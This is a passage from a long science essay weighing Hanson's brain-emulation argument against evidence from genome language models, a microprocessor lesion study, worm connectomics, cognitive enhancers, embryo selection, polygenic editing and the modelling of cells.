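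Researchers can still learn from an incomplete simulation. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* examines how syn3A separates its two copies of the chromosome. The researchers took the timing and shape of the growing cell from the average of 50 runs of the whole-cell model, which let them concentrate on the chromosomes. Asimov Press expects a working model of a brain to help people understand the original, and this study is a small example of a model helping in that way.

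### Genomes written by a language model

Step 2 faces a more serious challenge from genome language models. Engineers train these programs on DNA much as they train chatbots on text, by making them repeatedly predict the next letter in a sequence. A trained model can then write new sequences, but it doesn't explain why they should work.

Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models of this kind, called Evo, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). They based their designs on a virus called ΦX174, which has 11 genes and 5,386 letters of DNA. They trained the models further on related viruses, generated many candidate genomes, and used software to discard those that didn't look like a working virus of the right type. They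 tested about 300 designs in bacteria, and 16 produced viruses that could multiply.

Several of the new viruses beat ΦX174 in direct competition or burst their hosts sooner, and a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. One new virus used a protein like that of a distant relative of ΦX174 to pack its DNA, and the team confirmed with an electron microscope that this protein was in place inside the virus's shell.

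So the researchers made extensive and useful changes to a genome without first working out how all those changes would combine. The model may contain some understanding of viral genomes that no person can read out, but step 2 would still fail. Hanson's scenario requires that people can't usefully reorganise brains, and a program that could do it for them would change the scenario whether or not they understood the program.

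But the success depended on favourable conditions. Evolution had produced thousands of related viruses, so the models could train on many different genomes that worked. The team could tolerate about 95% of their designs failing because they could quickly see whether a virus killed bacteria in a dish. A virus also relies on its host cell for much of its reproduction.

Brains offer much less favourable conditions. Scans of many people would show how human brains differ, but would include few brains that were organised differently and were better at some task. Judging whether an altered mind was better at its job would also take far longer than seeing whether a virus kills bacteria.

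The ΦX174 genome is also much smaller than the minimal cell's, at about 1% of the length. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models, had generated sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome, but they only used software to check whether the genes resembled known ones, and did not put the sequences into cells. The bacteriophage experiment shows that prediction can replace explanation for a virus with 11 genes, when the designers have many examples and tests that are easy to run. This is an exception to step 2, though it is far from redesigning a brain.

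### Neuroscience on a microchip

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists taking many identical radios, removing parts or shooting them with metal particles, and recording which damage caused which fault. They would learn that many parts were important, but they could still be unable to repair a radio whose parts were all intact and only needed adjusting. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a precise, quantitative way to describe how parts work together, like engineers' circuit diagrams.

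Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar test on a real machine, the MOS 6502. This is the processor in the Apple I computer, and it is almost identical to the one in the Atari games console. Computer science students learn how processors like this work, so Jonas and Kording could compare the results of neuroscience methods with a correct explanation.

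They could run the test only because a group called Visual6502 had already copied the chip. The group removed the packaging from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how the chip's 3,510 main transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, are connected. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so this map was enough to build a simulator that runs the original games. Copying the chip required a rule for how each part behaves and a map of the connections, and step 3 of Hanson's argument requires the same for a brain.

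Jonas and Kording used the simulator to imitate a lesion study, in which researchers infer what part of a brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and then started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. A game counted as working if the system drew the first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Breaking any of the rest, a little over 1,560, made no difference.

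The chip's transistors perform small general operations such as adding digits, so none of them is specifically for *Donkey Kong*, even though the result seems to suggest that some are. Different games need different operations while they start up. If *Donkey Kong* subtracted two numbers before drawing its first picture and the other games didn't, a transistor in the subtraction circuit would look like a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Testing a fourth game that also subtracted would make that apparent specialisation disappear. The lesions correctly show what each game needs to start, but not what each transistor does.

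Several other standard methods produced convincing patterns that explained little. The switching rates of a few transistors depended on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular images, but none of these transistors was directly involved in setting the brightness. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method correctly picked out the chip's clock from the activity of all the transistors, but this doesn't explain how the chip computes.

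One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Brains have random activity and spare capacity, and healthy regions can take over some of the work of damaged ones. A typical neuron also has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalising from their chip. But they note that many of them should make the chip easier to study, because it has one physical type of transistor, no randomness and only a few thousand parts.

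The chip is misleadingly hard to study because a processor is a general-purpose machine, and almost everything distinctive about *Donkey Kong* is in the game's program, which is stored outside the chip. A brain's memories and skills, by contrast, depend at least partly on the strengths of its own synapses. Damage to a particular group of neurons could therefore reveal more about a particular ability than damage to a transistor reveals about a game.

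Damage to larger parts can also be more informative. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers hit with a hammer. She finds that those with display problems all have damaged video cards, and correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display pictures. Knowing this would help her repair a computer by swapping the card, but it wouldn't help her design a better one.

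Jonas and Kording say that their lesions of the chip would have been more meaningful if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic. They could also have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Better methods might therefore work on the chip, and they expect good methods for studying brains to work on it too.

Jonas and Kording's microchip study shows that complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it. They could record every wire and break any part, and a brain emulation would give neuroscientists similar access to a brain. The neuroscientists would still need good ideas about what to look for, and nobody can say in advance how long those would take to find.

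### A complete map of a worm

Jonas and Kording remark that, in scale and specialisation, their chip is more like *Caenorhabditis elegans* than like a mouse. *C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, after tracing the cells through electron microscope images of very thin slices. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the map cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total.

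The map helped to explain some simple behaviours. A worm moves backwards when touched near the head and forwards when touched near the tail. In 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used reconstructions of the wiring to trace the likely routes from six touch-sensitive neurons, through five pairs of intermediate neurons, to the neurons that drive the muscles. To find out what particular cells on these routes contributed, they killed them with a laser and watched how the worms responded to touch.

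But a map of connections leaves out much of what determines a circuit's behaviour. If two neurons excite each other, activity in one can keep the other active, and the pair may stay on. If they inhibit each other, the more active cell can silence the other, and the pair may work as a switch. If one excites and the other inhibits, activity may rise and fall. A map that shows only the two connections fits all three cases. If each of ten connections could be excitatory or inhibitory, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, before accounting for how strong the connections are or how each cell responds.

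Neurons also communicate without direct connections, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that can drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells some distance away. A map of every fibre and synapse in the worm would not include these signals.

Researchers have engineered worms whose neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. Saul Kato and colleagues used this method to record many of the neurons in the worm's head at once. In *Global brain dynamics embed the motor command sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), they found that a large share of the neurons shared a repeating pattern of activity, whose stages corresponded to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worm's brain activity was much simpler than if each neuron had varied independently. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand the worm's brain, although the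 wiring map alone hadn't revealed the pattern.

When two neurons become active together, a recording alone may not show whether one is driving the other or a third is driving both. To address this, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and measured how the others responded. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) reports their measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head.

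The measured signals differed from those the team had predicted from the anatomy. Some neurons responded when the team activated cells they had no direct connection to. The team then tested mutant worms that have difficulty releasing neuropeptides, and many of these responses disappeared. Some neuropeptide-dependent responses took less than a second, so modellers can't treat this kind of signalling as just a slow background influence. The new measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did.

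Modellers have tried to turn the worm data into a digital animal. The OpenWorm project combined the map of connections with models of ion channels and a simulated body, and a later Chinese project, BAAIWorm, added feedback between the brain, the body and its surroundings. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls both remarkable given their limited funding, but says they still reproduce only a narrow range of behaviour, often inaccurately. He notes that sceptics of brain emulation often cite the worm, arguing that if nearly forty years with a map of 302 neurons haven't produced a convincing digital worm, there is little hope for anything larger.

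Part of this complaint is fair. The wiring map supplied much less of what an emulation needs than people might assume. A scan used to emulate a brain would also have to reveal enough about each neuron's chemistry for someone to choose the right cell model, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still can't reliably infer function from structure. They add that most models largely omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as neuropeptides adjust how neurons behave.

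But the worm doesn't refute step 3, which requires good models of the cells. For most of those forty years, nobody had the measurements to build them. Even now, according to Schons, recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons. Few people have worked on the problem either, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Size also isn't a perfect guide to difficulty, since flies have far more neurons than the worm, yet models based on fly connectomes have reproduced the activity of some known circuits.

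The lack of a good digital worm is weak evidence that emulation is impossible and stronger evidence that cell models are hard to get. A better test is becoming feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to use light to control the worm's neurons and measure how each one turns its inputs into outputs. If researchers built a digital worm from those measurements and it still behaved wrongly, that would be much stronger evidence against step 3 than we have today.

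## What can be changed in a living human brain

People already change human brains in useful ways without a working model of one. Coffee keeps drivers awake, surgeons stop tremors with implanted electrodes, and some companies will rank a couple's embryos by how long the children are likely to stay in education. These practices bear on step 2 of Hanson's argument, the claim that large and useful changes to a brain require deep understanding. If people had already found large improvements by trial and error, this claim would be hard to defend.

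So far researchers have mostly found small gains. The physicist Stephen Hsu makes the best case for much larger ones, arguing that many small genetic changes could add up to an enormous increase in intelligence, even if nobody knows what the genes do.

### Stimulant drugs

Doctors found the mental effects of amphetamine partly by accident. In 1937 Charles Bradley, who ran a children's hospital in Rhode Island, gave it to some of his patients, hoping to relieve their headaches, and noticed that many did much better at their schoolwork. Pharmacologists later learned that amphetamine and methylphenidate (Ritalin) raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. They know less about modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy and healthy people take to stay alert. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, which describes a randomised trial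 of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine, calls modafinil's mode of action "less clear".

To compare such drugs, researchers divide the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials and found the following effects.

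| Drug | Overall effect (standard deviations) | Abilities that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Memory updating (0.28) |
| Dexamphetamine | No significant effect | None |

An effect of 0.21 would equal about three points on an IQ test. It means a typical person on methylphenidate would do better than about 58% of people on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing.

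Earlier estimates varied widely. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues that put the effect of methylphenidate at 1.4 standard deviations, although *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* notes that the same analysis found no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control). *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures. The researchers designed the trial to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the table.

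Even when drugs improve cognition, the result is hard to call a redesign. The drugs are tweaks, since they only adjust chemical signals that the brain already uses. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that they work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes in a small region deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. The modern treatment also began with a chance observation. In 1987 the French neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid was preparing to destroy a small piece of a patient's brain to stop a tremor. Surgeons usually tested the spot with an electric current first, and Benabid noticed that rapid pulses stopped the tremor as long as the current was on.

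Knowledge of the brain's circuits contributed more to the next step. In 1990 neuroscientists reported that damaging a region called the subthalamic nucleus relieved Parkinson's-like symptoms in monkeys. Benabid's team then stimulated the same region in people with Parkinson's, and it became a standard target. But neuroscientists still disagree about why the pulses help, and doctors choose the settings largely by adjusting them and watching how the patient responds.

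Stimulation for depression had a stronger basis in theory but worse results. Brain scans had shown unusual activity in one region in depressed patients, and several of the first people stimulated there improved greatly. A larger controlled trial then found no significant advantage over electrodes that were switched off, so knowing where activity is abnormal evidently wasn't enough to know how to correct it.

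Limited evidence suggests that stimulation could also improve memory. In 2008 surgeons in Toronto described a man whose brain they had stimulated to try to reduce his appetite. He unexpectedly had vivid memories of his past, and he later did better on some memory tests when the current was on. A later controlled trial in people with Alzheimer's disease found no clear overall benefit. Nobody has shown a large, lasting gain in a healthy person, though few researchers would try, because the surgery can cause bleeding and infection.

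### Why evolution hasn't already made the change

Small gains are roughly what one would expect if evolution had already found most of the easy improvements. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this idea into a test for proposed enhancements: if the change would be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved it? Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

One reason a drug might improve on the evolved brain is that the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and for most of human history food was scarce. A drug that gave people more mental energy and made them burn more calories might have been bad for a hunter-gatherer overall but good for an office worker. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the earlier chapter, applies similar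 reasoning to methylphenidate. The drug helps people concentrate but reduces a more relaxed awareness of their surroundings, which matters less in an office than among predators. Modafinil, which lets people sleep less, is harder to judge. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so sleeping less could have hidden harms.

Another acceptable answer is that evolution couldn't have made the change, or hasn't had time. No animal could evolve a silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck when a change would be useful only once complete and every small step towards it would do harm. Even useful changes spread slowly. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

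Finally, people may value something that evolution doesn't favour. Contraceptives pass the test easily, because people often want to avoid having children and natural selection favours those who have them. A treatment that made people happier could pass for the same reason.

If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, since the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed. They mention that "Doogie" mice, engineered to have better memories, also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. But this advice is only a presumption, and good evidence from trials or long experience can outweigh it.

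Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that this reasoning assumes evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is a way to find where it doesn't, and that anyone who overrates evolution will only be too cautious. The reply is fair, but the test still depends on knowing why a trait evolved, and plausible evolutionary stories are easy to invent. The test is therefore useful for deciding which changes to investigate, but can't establish that a particular change is safe.

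All three answers allow for improving the brain without understanding it deeply. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing a car. Hanson's scenario allows for changes of that sort. Hsu's argument challenges the scenario more, because he thinks people could go far beyond the ordinary human range with equally little understanding.

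### What geneticists can predict

Hsu's approach depends on knowing which genetic variants are associated with higher ability. To find them, geneticists read the DNA of very many people at millions of places where it commonly differs, and look for variants that are more common in people with more of a trait. They can do this without knowing what any of the variants does.

In the largest study of this kind on education, *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) analysed data on 3,037,499 people of European ancestry. They found 3,952 roughly independent variants associated with years of schooling. One extra copy of the median variant was associated with only 1.4 more weeks of schooling. They then combined small effects from across the genome into a single score for each person, called a polygenic index, which explained 12–16%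 of the variation in schooling.

In one American sample, about 7% of people in the lowest tenth of index scores had finished college, compared with about 71% in the highest tenth. But schooling varied so much among people with similar scores that Okbay and colleagues say a person's index can't meaningfully predict how much schooling that person will complete.

A high score may also be associated with more schooling for reasons other than the person's own genes. Parents who pass on the favourable variants tend to be better educated, and may give their children more help. When Okbay and colleagues took the parents' scores into account, the association between a person's score and schooling fell by about half. The drop was much smaller for cognitive performance. However, *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that scores predicted IQ 48% less well within families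 than between them. Choosing among siblings relies on prediction within a family.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos and can implant only one or two. A clinic could calculate a polygenic index for each embryo and choose the highest. The likely gain is easy to estimate. The index explains 13.3% of the variation in schooling on average, so a difference of one standard deviation in the index goes with √0.133 = 0.36 standard deviations of schooling. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the indices of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation about 1/√2 = 0.71 times as large. The expected gain over the average embryo is therefore

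gain = (lead of the best embryo) × 0.71 × 0.36,

where the lead is in standard deviations of the embryos' own indices. If only half of the association comes from the embryo's own genes, the gain is half as large.

| Embryos | Expected lead of the best | Gain if the whole association is direct | Gain if half of it is direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
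| 100 | 2.51 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The gain rises very slowly with the number of embryos, because the best of 100 isn't much better than the best of 10. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion for intelligence and height, estimating that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres on average. In the large families they examined, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest only a quarter of the time.

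Embryo selection can be more useful against disease, depending on how parents choose. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) calculated that rejecting only the embryos at very high risk achieves little, whereas implanting the one at lowest risk can substantially reduce the chance of a particular disease. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary on that work, still judged that the method has few benefits. *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the evidence comes from models like these, not from children born after screening. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that the method isn't ready for fertility clinics.

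### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing wouldn't be limited to the combinations of genetic variants that two parents can produce. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) models the possible effects of changing up to ten variants in an embryo. It assumes that the variants identified in published studies actually cause the differences associated with them.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
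|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Some of these reductions are so large because the protective version of a gene can be rare. If only 1% of copies in the population are protective, the average person has 1.98 risky copies out of two, so nearly everyone would benefit from the edit. Yet the variant explains little of the present variation between people, because so few have it. LDL cholesterol has several such variants, and the model predicted that editing five places in the genome would lower it by about five standard deviations. By comparison, Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need to choose from tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation.

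Nobody can yet edit tens or hundreds of causal variants, but Visscher and colleagues think it might become possible in about 30 years. They acknowledge that geneticists know very few of the causal variants for common diseases with certainty, and that editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. Their predictions also depend on choosing the right variants. If the two most important of the ten variants for coronary artery disease turned out not to cause the disease, the predicted reduction in risk would drop from 32-fold to less than 10-fold. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell wrote a critical commentary in *Nature*, titled *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven — despite rosy predictions*.

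Gene editing can be much more powerful when the biological mechanism is known. Doctors can now treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells to produce more fetal haemoglobin, a form of the oxygen-carrying protein that people normally make before birth. The edit targets a gene that controls fetal haemoglobin, and it has a far larger effect than the common variant that geneticists had found at the same place in the genome. Visscher and colleagues suggest that editors could target similar controls for other traits, but note that this requires more biological knowledge than a list of variants provides. Nobody has that knowledge for intelligence, so an editor would have only the list to work from.

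### Hsu's argument for very large gains

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that a great deal can be changed. He thinks thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence and that their effects mostly add up, so each variant raises or lowers intelligence by about the same amount whichever others a person has. Someone editing a genome could then choose the better variant at each site without knowing how any of them works.

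A simple model gives the size of the possible gain. Suppose N variants affect a trait. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so there are 2N copies. Suppose also that each copy is equally likely to be the better or the worse version, and that each better copy adds the same amount to the trait.

1. The number of better copies a person has is like the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin, so the average is N.
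2. Its standard deviation is √(2N × ½ × ½) = √(N/2).
3. The best possible genotype has 2N better copies, which is N more than the average.
4. Dividing N by √(N/2) gives √(2N), the number of standard deviations between the best genotype and the average person.

With N = 5,000, the average person has 5,000 better copies and the standard deviation is 50. The best genotype has 10,000 better copies, 100 standard deviations above the average.

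The number is so large because independent variants mostly cancel out. Nearly everyone has between 4,850 and 5,150 of the better copies, a narrow band in the middle of the possible range. Hsu's own calculation uses about 10,000 variants and a simpler formula, √N, which also gives 100. Hsu translates this into an IQ of over 1,000 in Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If genes account for half of the variation in the trait, 100 standard deviations of genetic difference amount to only 71 standard deviations of the trait itself. Unequal effects also reduce the figure, since a few strong variants then account for much of the variation. The frequencies of the variants matter even more. Hsu believes most of the relevant variants are uncommon and harmful, so people already have the better version at most places. In his illustration,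 the average person has 1,000 of 10,000 possible harmful variants, and someone three standard deviations above the average has 900. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 would gain about 30 standard deviations, not 100.

These corrections to the figure don't answer Hsu's argument, which could survive a much larger reduction. Even a gain of 10 standard deviations would take a person far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

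He also has evidence that the effects add up. If they do, people should resemble their relatives roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and the IQ correlations he cites fit this fairly well: 0.77 for identical twins who grew up apart, 0.47 for siblings who grew up together and 0.05 for adoptive siblings. A study by Okbay and colleagues also supports this. In a sample of over 2.5 million people, they looked for variants where two copies don't have twice the effect of one, and found none that met their statistical threshold.

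Breeding provides the most impressive evidence. Farmers have bred chickens that lay almost an egg a day, compared with about one a month for their wild relatives. In an experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, researchers repeatedly selected maize plants for high or low oil content, which they could do without understanding how a plant makes oil. After more than 100 generations, the high and low strains differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection was still having an effect.

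### Whether the effects would keep adding up

Hsu's argument is weakest where it extrapolates from ordinary people to people unlike any who have lived. Suppose that moving x standard deviations from the average changes ability by x − x²/100. At x = 3, the change is 2.91 instead of 3, so it would be very hard to distinguish this curve from a straight line by studying existing people. But the curve gives a gain of only 21 at x = 30, peaks at 25 when x = 50, and falls to zero at x = 100, so the curve and the line lead to completely different conclusions about the best genotype.

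The results on schooling show how badly linear extrapolation can mislead. If an average person has half of the better copies of Okbay and colleagues' 3,952 variants, replacing the rest would mean changing 3,952 copies. At 1.4 weeks each, this would add about 5,500 weeks, or more than a century, of schooling. Even if only half of each effect is direct, the total would still be about 50 extra years. Schooling has an obvious upper limit. Intelligence may not, and nobody knows where its limit would be.

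Hsu himself explains why additive patterns are weak evidence about the underlying biology. If two variants each have a frequency of 10%, only 1% of copies of the genome would carry both. Even strong interactions between uncommon variants therefore contribute little to the differences between people. He accepts that genes form complicated nonlinear systems and argues only that most differences between people come from simple adjustments to them.

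Hsu could reasonably reply that if most harmful variants are uncommon, an editor would mainly be replacing them with versions that most people already have. Any two of those common versions already occur together in many healthy people, so an interaction between just two of them is unlikely to cause unexpected harm. But nobody has observed a person who has the common version at all 10,000 places.

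Interactions too weak to detect at any single variant can add up when many genes change in the same direction. Children of first cousins inherit two identical copies of a gene more often than other children do. Okbay and colleagues estimate that this reduces their schooling by about one month on average, though the statistical evidence is weak.

Anyone editing genes to raise intelligence would also need to know which variants to change. Neighbouring pieces of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant can be correlated with higher intelligence only because it sits near one that affects it. Editing the wrong variant would not raise intelligence and might cause other harm. Larger samples and laboratory experiments should reduce this problem, and solving it doesn't require a theory of how the brain thinks.

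Side effects would be harder to avoid. Visscher and colleagues call pleiotropy, where one genetic variant affects several traits, "the norm in genetics", and warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive. Removing an apparently bad variant can also remove a benefit. The ε4 version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but Bostrom and colleagues note that it also reduces diarrhoea in childhood.

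Bostrom and Sandberg's test helps to identify which variants are safer to edit. Rare, slightly harmful mutations persist because new ones keep arising and natural selection removes them slowly, so an editor could remove many of them with some confidence. Removing a common variant that lowers intelligence is riskier, because it may have become common through some other benefit. If Hsu is right that most of the relevant variants are uncommon, the test favours his position more than his critics might expect.

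Breeding succeeds partly because each generation is tested. The maize plants had to grow and reproduce before the researchers could select from them, so genetic combinations that didn't work disappeared. Breeders could also sacrifice other traits, as chicken farmers have done with hens whose bones break easily because so much calcium goes into eggshells. Someone who made thousands of genetic changes to a human embryo at once would skip the tests between generations. Repeating the maize programme in people would include those tests, but it would take about 2,500 years.

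The evidence makes gains of a few standard deviations conceivable but gives almost no support to a figure of 100. Even the smaller gains would be an exception to the idea that large improvements require deep understanding. Genetics allows this because there are many working examples to learn from, which is much the same reason that a language model could write working viruses. But tests on people would take decades, and most attempts would have to succeed because each failure would affect a child.

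Hsu expects geneticists to predict intelligence from DNA without fully understanding how the brain works. But when he discusses the inner workings of machine intelligences and biological brains in *Nautilus*, he finds it "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension."

When an editor changes a few letters of DNA in an embryo, the embryo's development then produces a brain in which billions of cells have adjusted to one another. An adult's brain has already been through that process, and many of the helpful variants probably act while the brain is growing, so editing them in an adult would do much less. A surgeon also couldn't use a list of these variants to work out which of the adult's synapses to change, because a genome isn't a plan of the finished brain.

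## How an emulation could work without being understood

A surgeon who wanted to improve an adult's brain by rewiring it would have to know what the existing synapses do, whereas someone copying the brain would only have to reproduce them. Step 3 of Hanson's argument, that engineers need to understand only the brain's cells to emulate it, depends on this difference.

### Two ways to move an old program

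Suppose a company wants to run a forty-year-old payroll program on a new computer. Its programmers could write a new program to do the same job, an approach Hanson described to Horgan as watching the old program, guessing how it works, and writing new software based on the guess. The new program will lack any rule that the programmers overlook. If the old one rounds overtime down for a few long-serving employees and nobody remembers this, the new one will pay them the wrong amount.

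The programmers could instead write an emulator, as people have done for Atari games. The payroll program could then run unchanged, and it would go on rounding overtime even if nobody knew about the rule. Similarly, a brain emulation would carry over habits and memories that no scientist had identified.

The drawback is that a small mistake in an emulator can do a lot of damage. If the emulator adds numbers incorrectly, everything that uses addition may go wrong, and the symptoms may appear far from the cause, whereas a mistake in one rule of a payroll program spoils only one feature. Emulator writers can find such mistakes by running the same instruction on the original machine and comparing the results. To emulate a brain without understanding it, engineers would need a similar way to check their work.

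### What engineers need to know at each stage

Hanson told Horgan that emulation requires three technologies, none of them good enough yet: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers.

To scan a brain with today's most detailed methods, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces the fibres from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers can do all this without knowing what a circuit is for, but they have to know which features of the cells to record. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of features a central unresolved question. An emulation might need details of particular proteins, of gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons) or of glia, the brain's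 other main class of cells. Electron microscopes reveal little about proteins. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, can preserve labels on particular proteins, but researchers must choose which ones to label.

To model cells, engineers need a general rule for each type of cell and a way to set its numbers for each individual cell from the scan. Suppose two neurons of the same type fire at different voltages because they contain different amounts of some protein. If the scan doesn't show that protein, even a perfect rule for the type will predict the wrong voltage for at least one of them.

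How much detail the rules need is an open question. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, covers eleven levels of detail. The following five show the range.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Neural populations | The combined activity of a whole group of neurons |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and how strongly it affects others |
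| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in different parts of each neuron |
| Metabolites and neurotransmitters | Concentrations of chemicals as well as electrical activity |
| Individual molecules | Single molecules, such as those that carry signals between cells |

Participants in a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected that an emulation would need to model the brain at the level of spiking networks, perhaps with some membrane states and chemical concentrations added. This is still an informed guess. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that modellers have no settled rule even for dividing up a single neuron. The most detailed models split it into thousands of compartments. Merging compartments saves computing time but gradually makes the model less accurate. How many compartments are enough depends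 on how the model is tested.

Running the model takes almost no further knowledge of the brain, but some choices about how to run it can change how the emulated brain behaves. Computers advance a simulation in small time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons can start firing together when they shouldn't, but halving the step length typically doubles the computation. Engineers would also have to choose how precisely to store each synapse's strength. For a model with 100 trillion synapses, using eight bytes per synapse takes 800 terabytes, while using one byte takes 100 terabytes. They would have to test whether a version with longer steps or lower precision still behaves like the original person.

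### Hanson's bet on simple cells

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the simpler the cell models can be, the less detail a scan has to capture and the less computing an emulation needs. He therefore thinks the difficulty of emulation depends mainly on how hard cells are to model, and he bets that people can model brain cells more simply than they can model whole brains.

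He doesn't claim that a neuron is simple. It has to feed itself, repair itself and resist infection, but an emulation can ignore most of the machinery for those tasks. A cell model only has to cover the signal processing that the cell does *for the brain*.

Hanson accepts that the bet could fail, because the best model of a brain could be simpler than the best model of a cell, even though a brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains. This would require a much simpler way to produce intelligence than the one evolution found, and evolution's way would have to depend on intricate properties of cells that no modeller can leave out. Hanson finds this combination unlikely. Brains do a very wide range of tasks, so he expects any substitute for a whole brain to be complex.

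His evidence about cells comes from the parts of the nervous system that people can already replace. He says that cells seem to play a fairly simple role where the brain first processes sight and sound. A cochlear implant, for example, does the job of damaged cells in the inner ear, and many users can follow speech with it. Its processor splits sound into frequency bands, and electrodes pass the result to the auditory nerve.

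This is modest support, because the implant replaces cells at the edge of the nervous system, and the user's brain spends months learning to interpret its crude signals. An emulation would have no healthy brain behind it to compensate. Scientists would also expect to succeed first with early sensory processing, since they can control its inputs exactly. Hanson adds that most cells in most organs do something simple for the body. But neurons have to store what a person has learned, unlike red blood cells, which can carry oxygen without keeping any record of their past.

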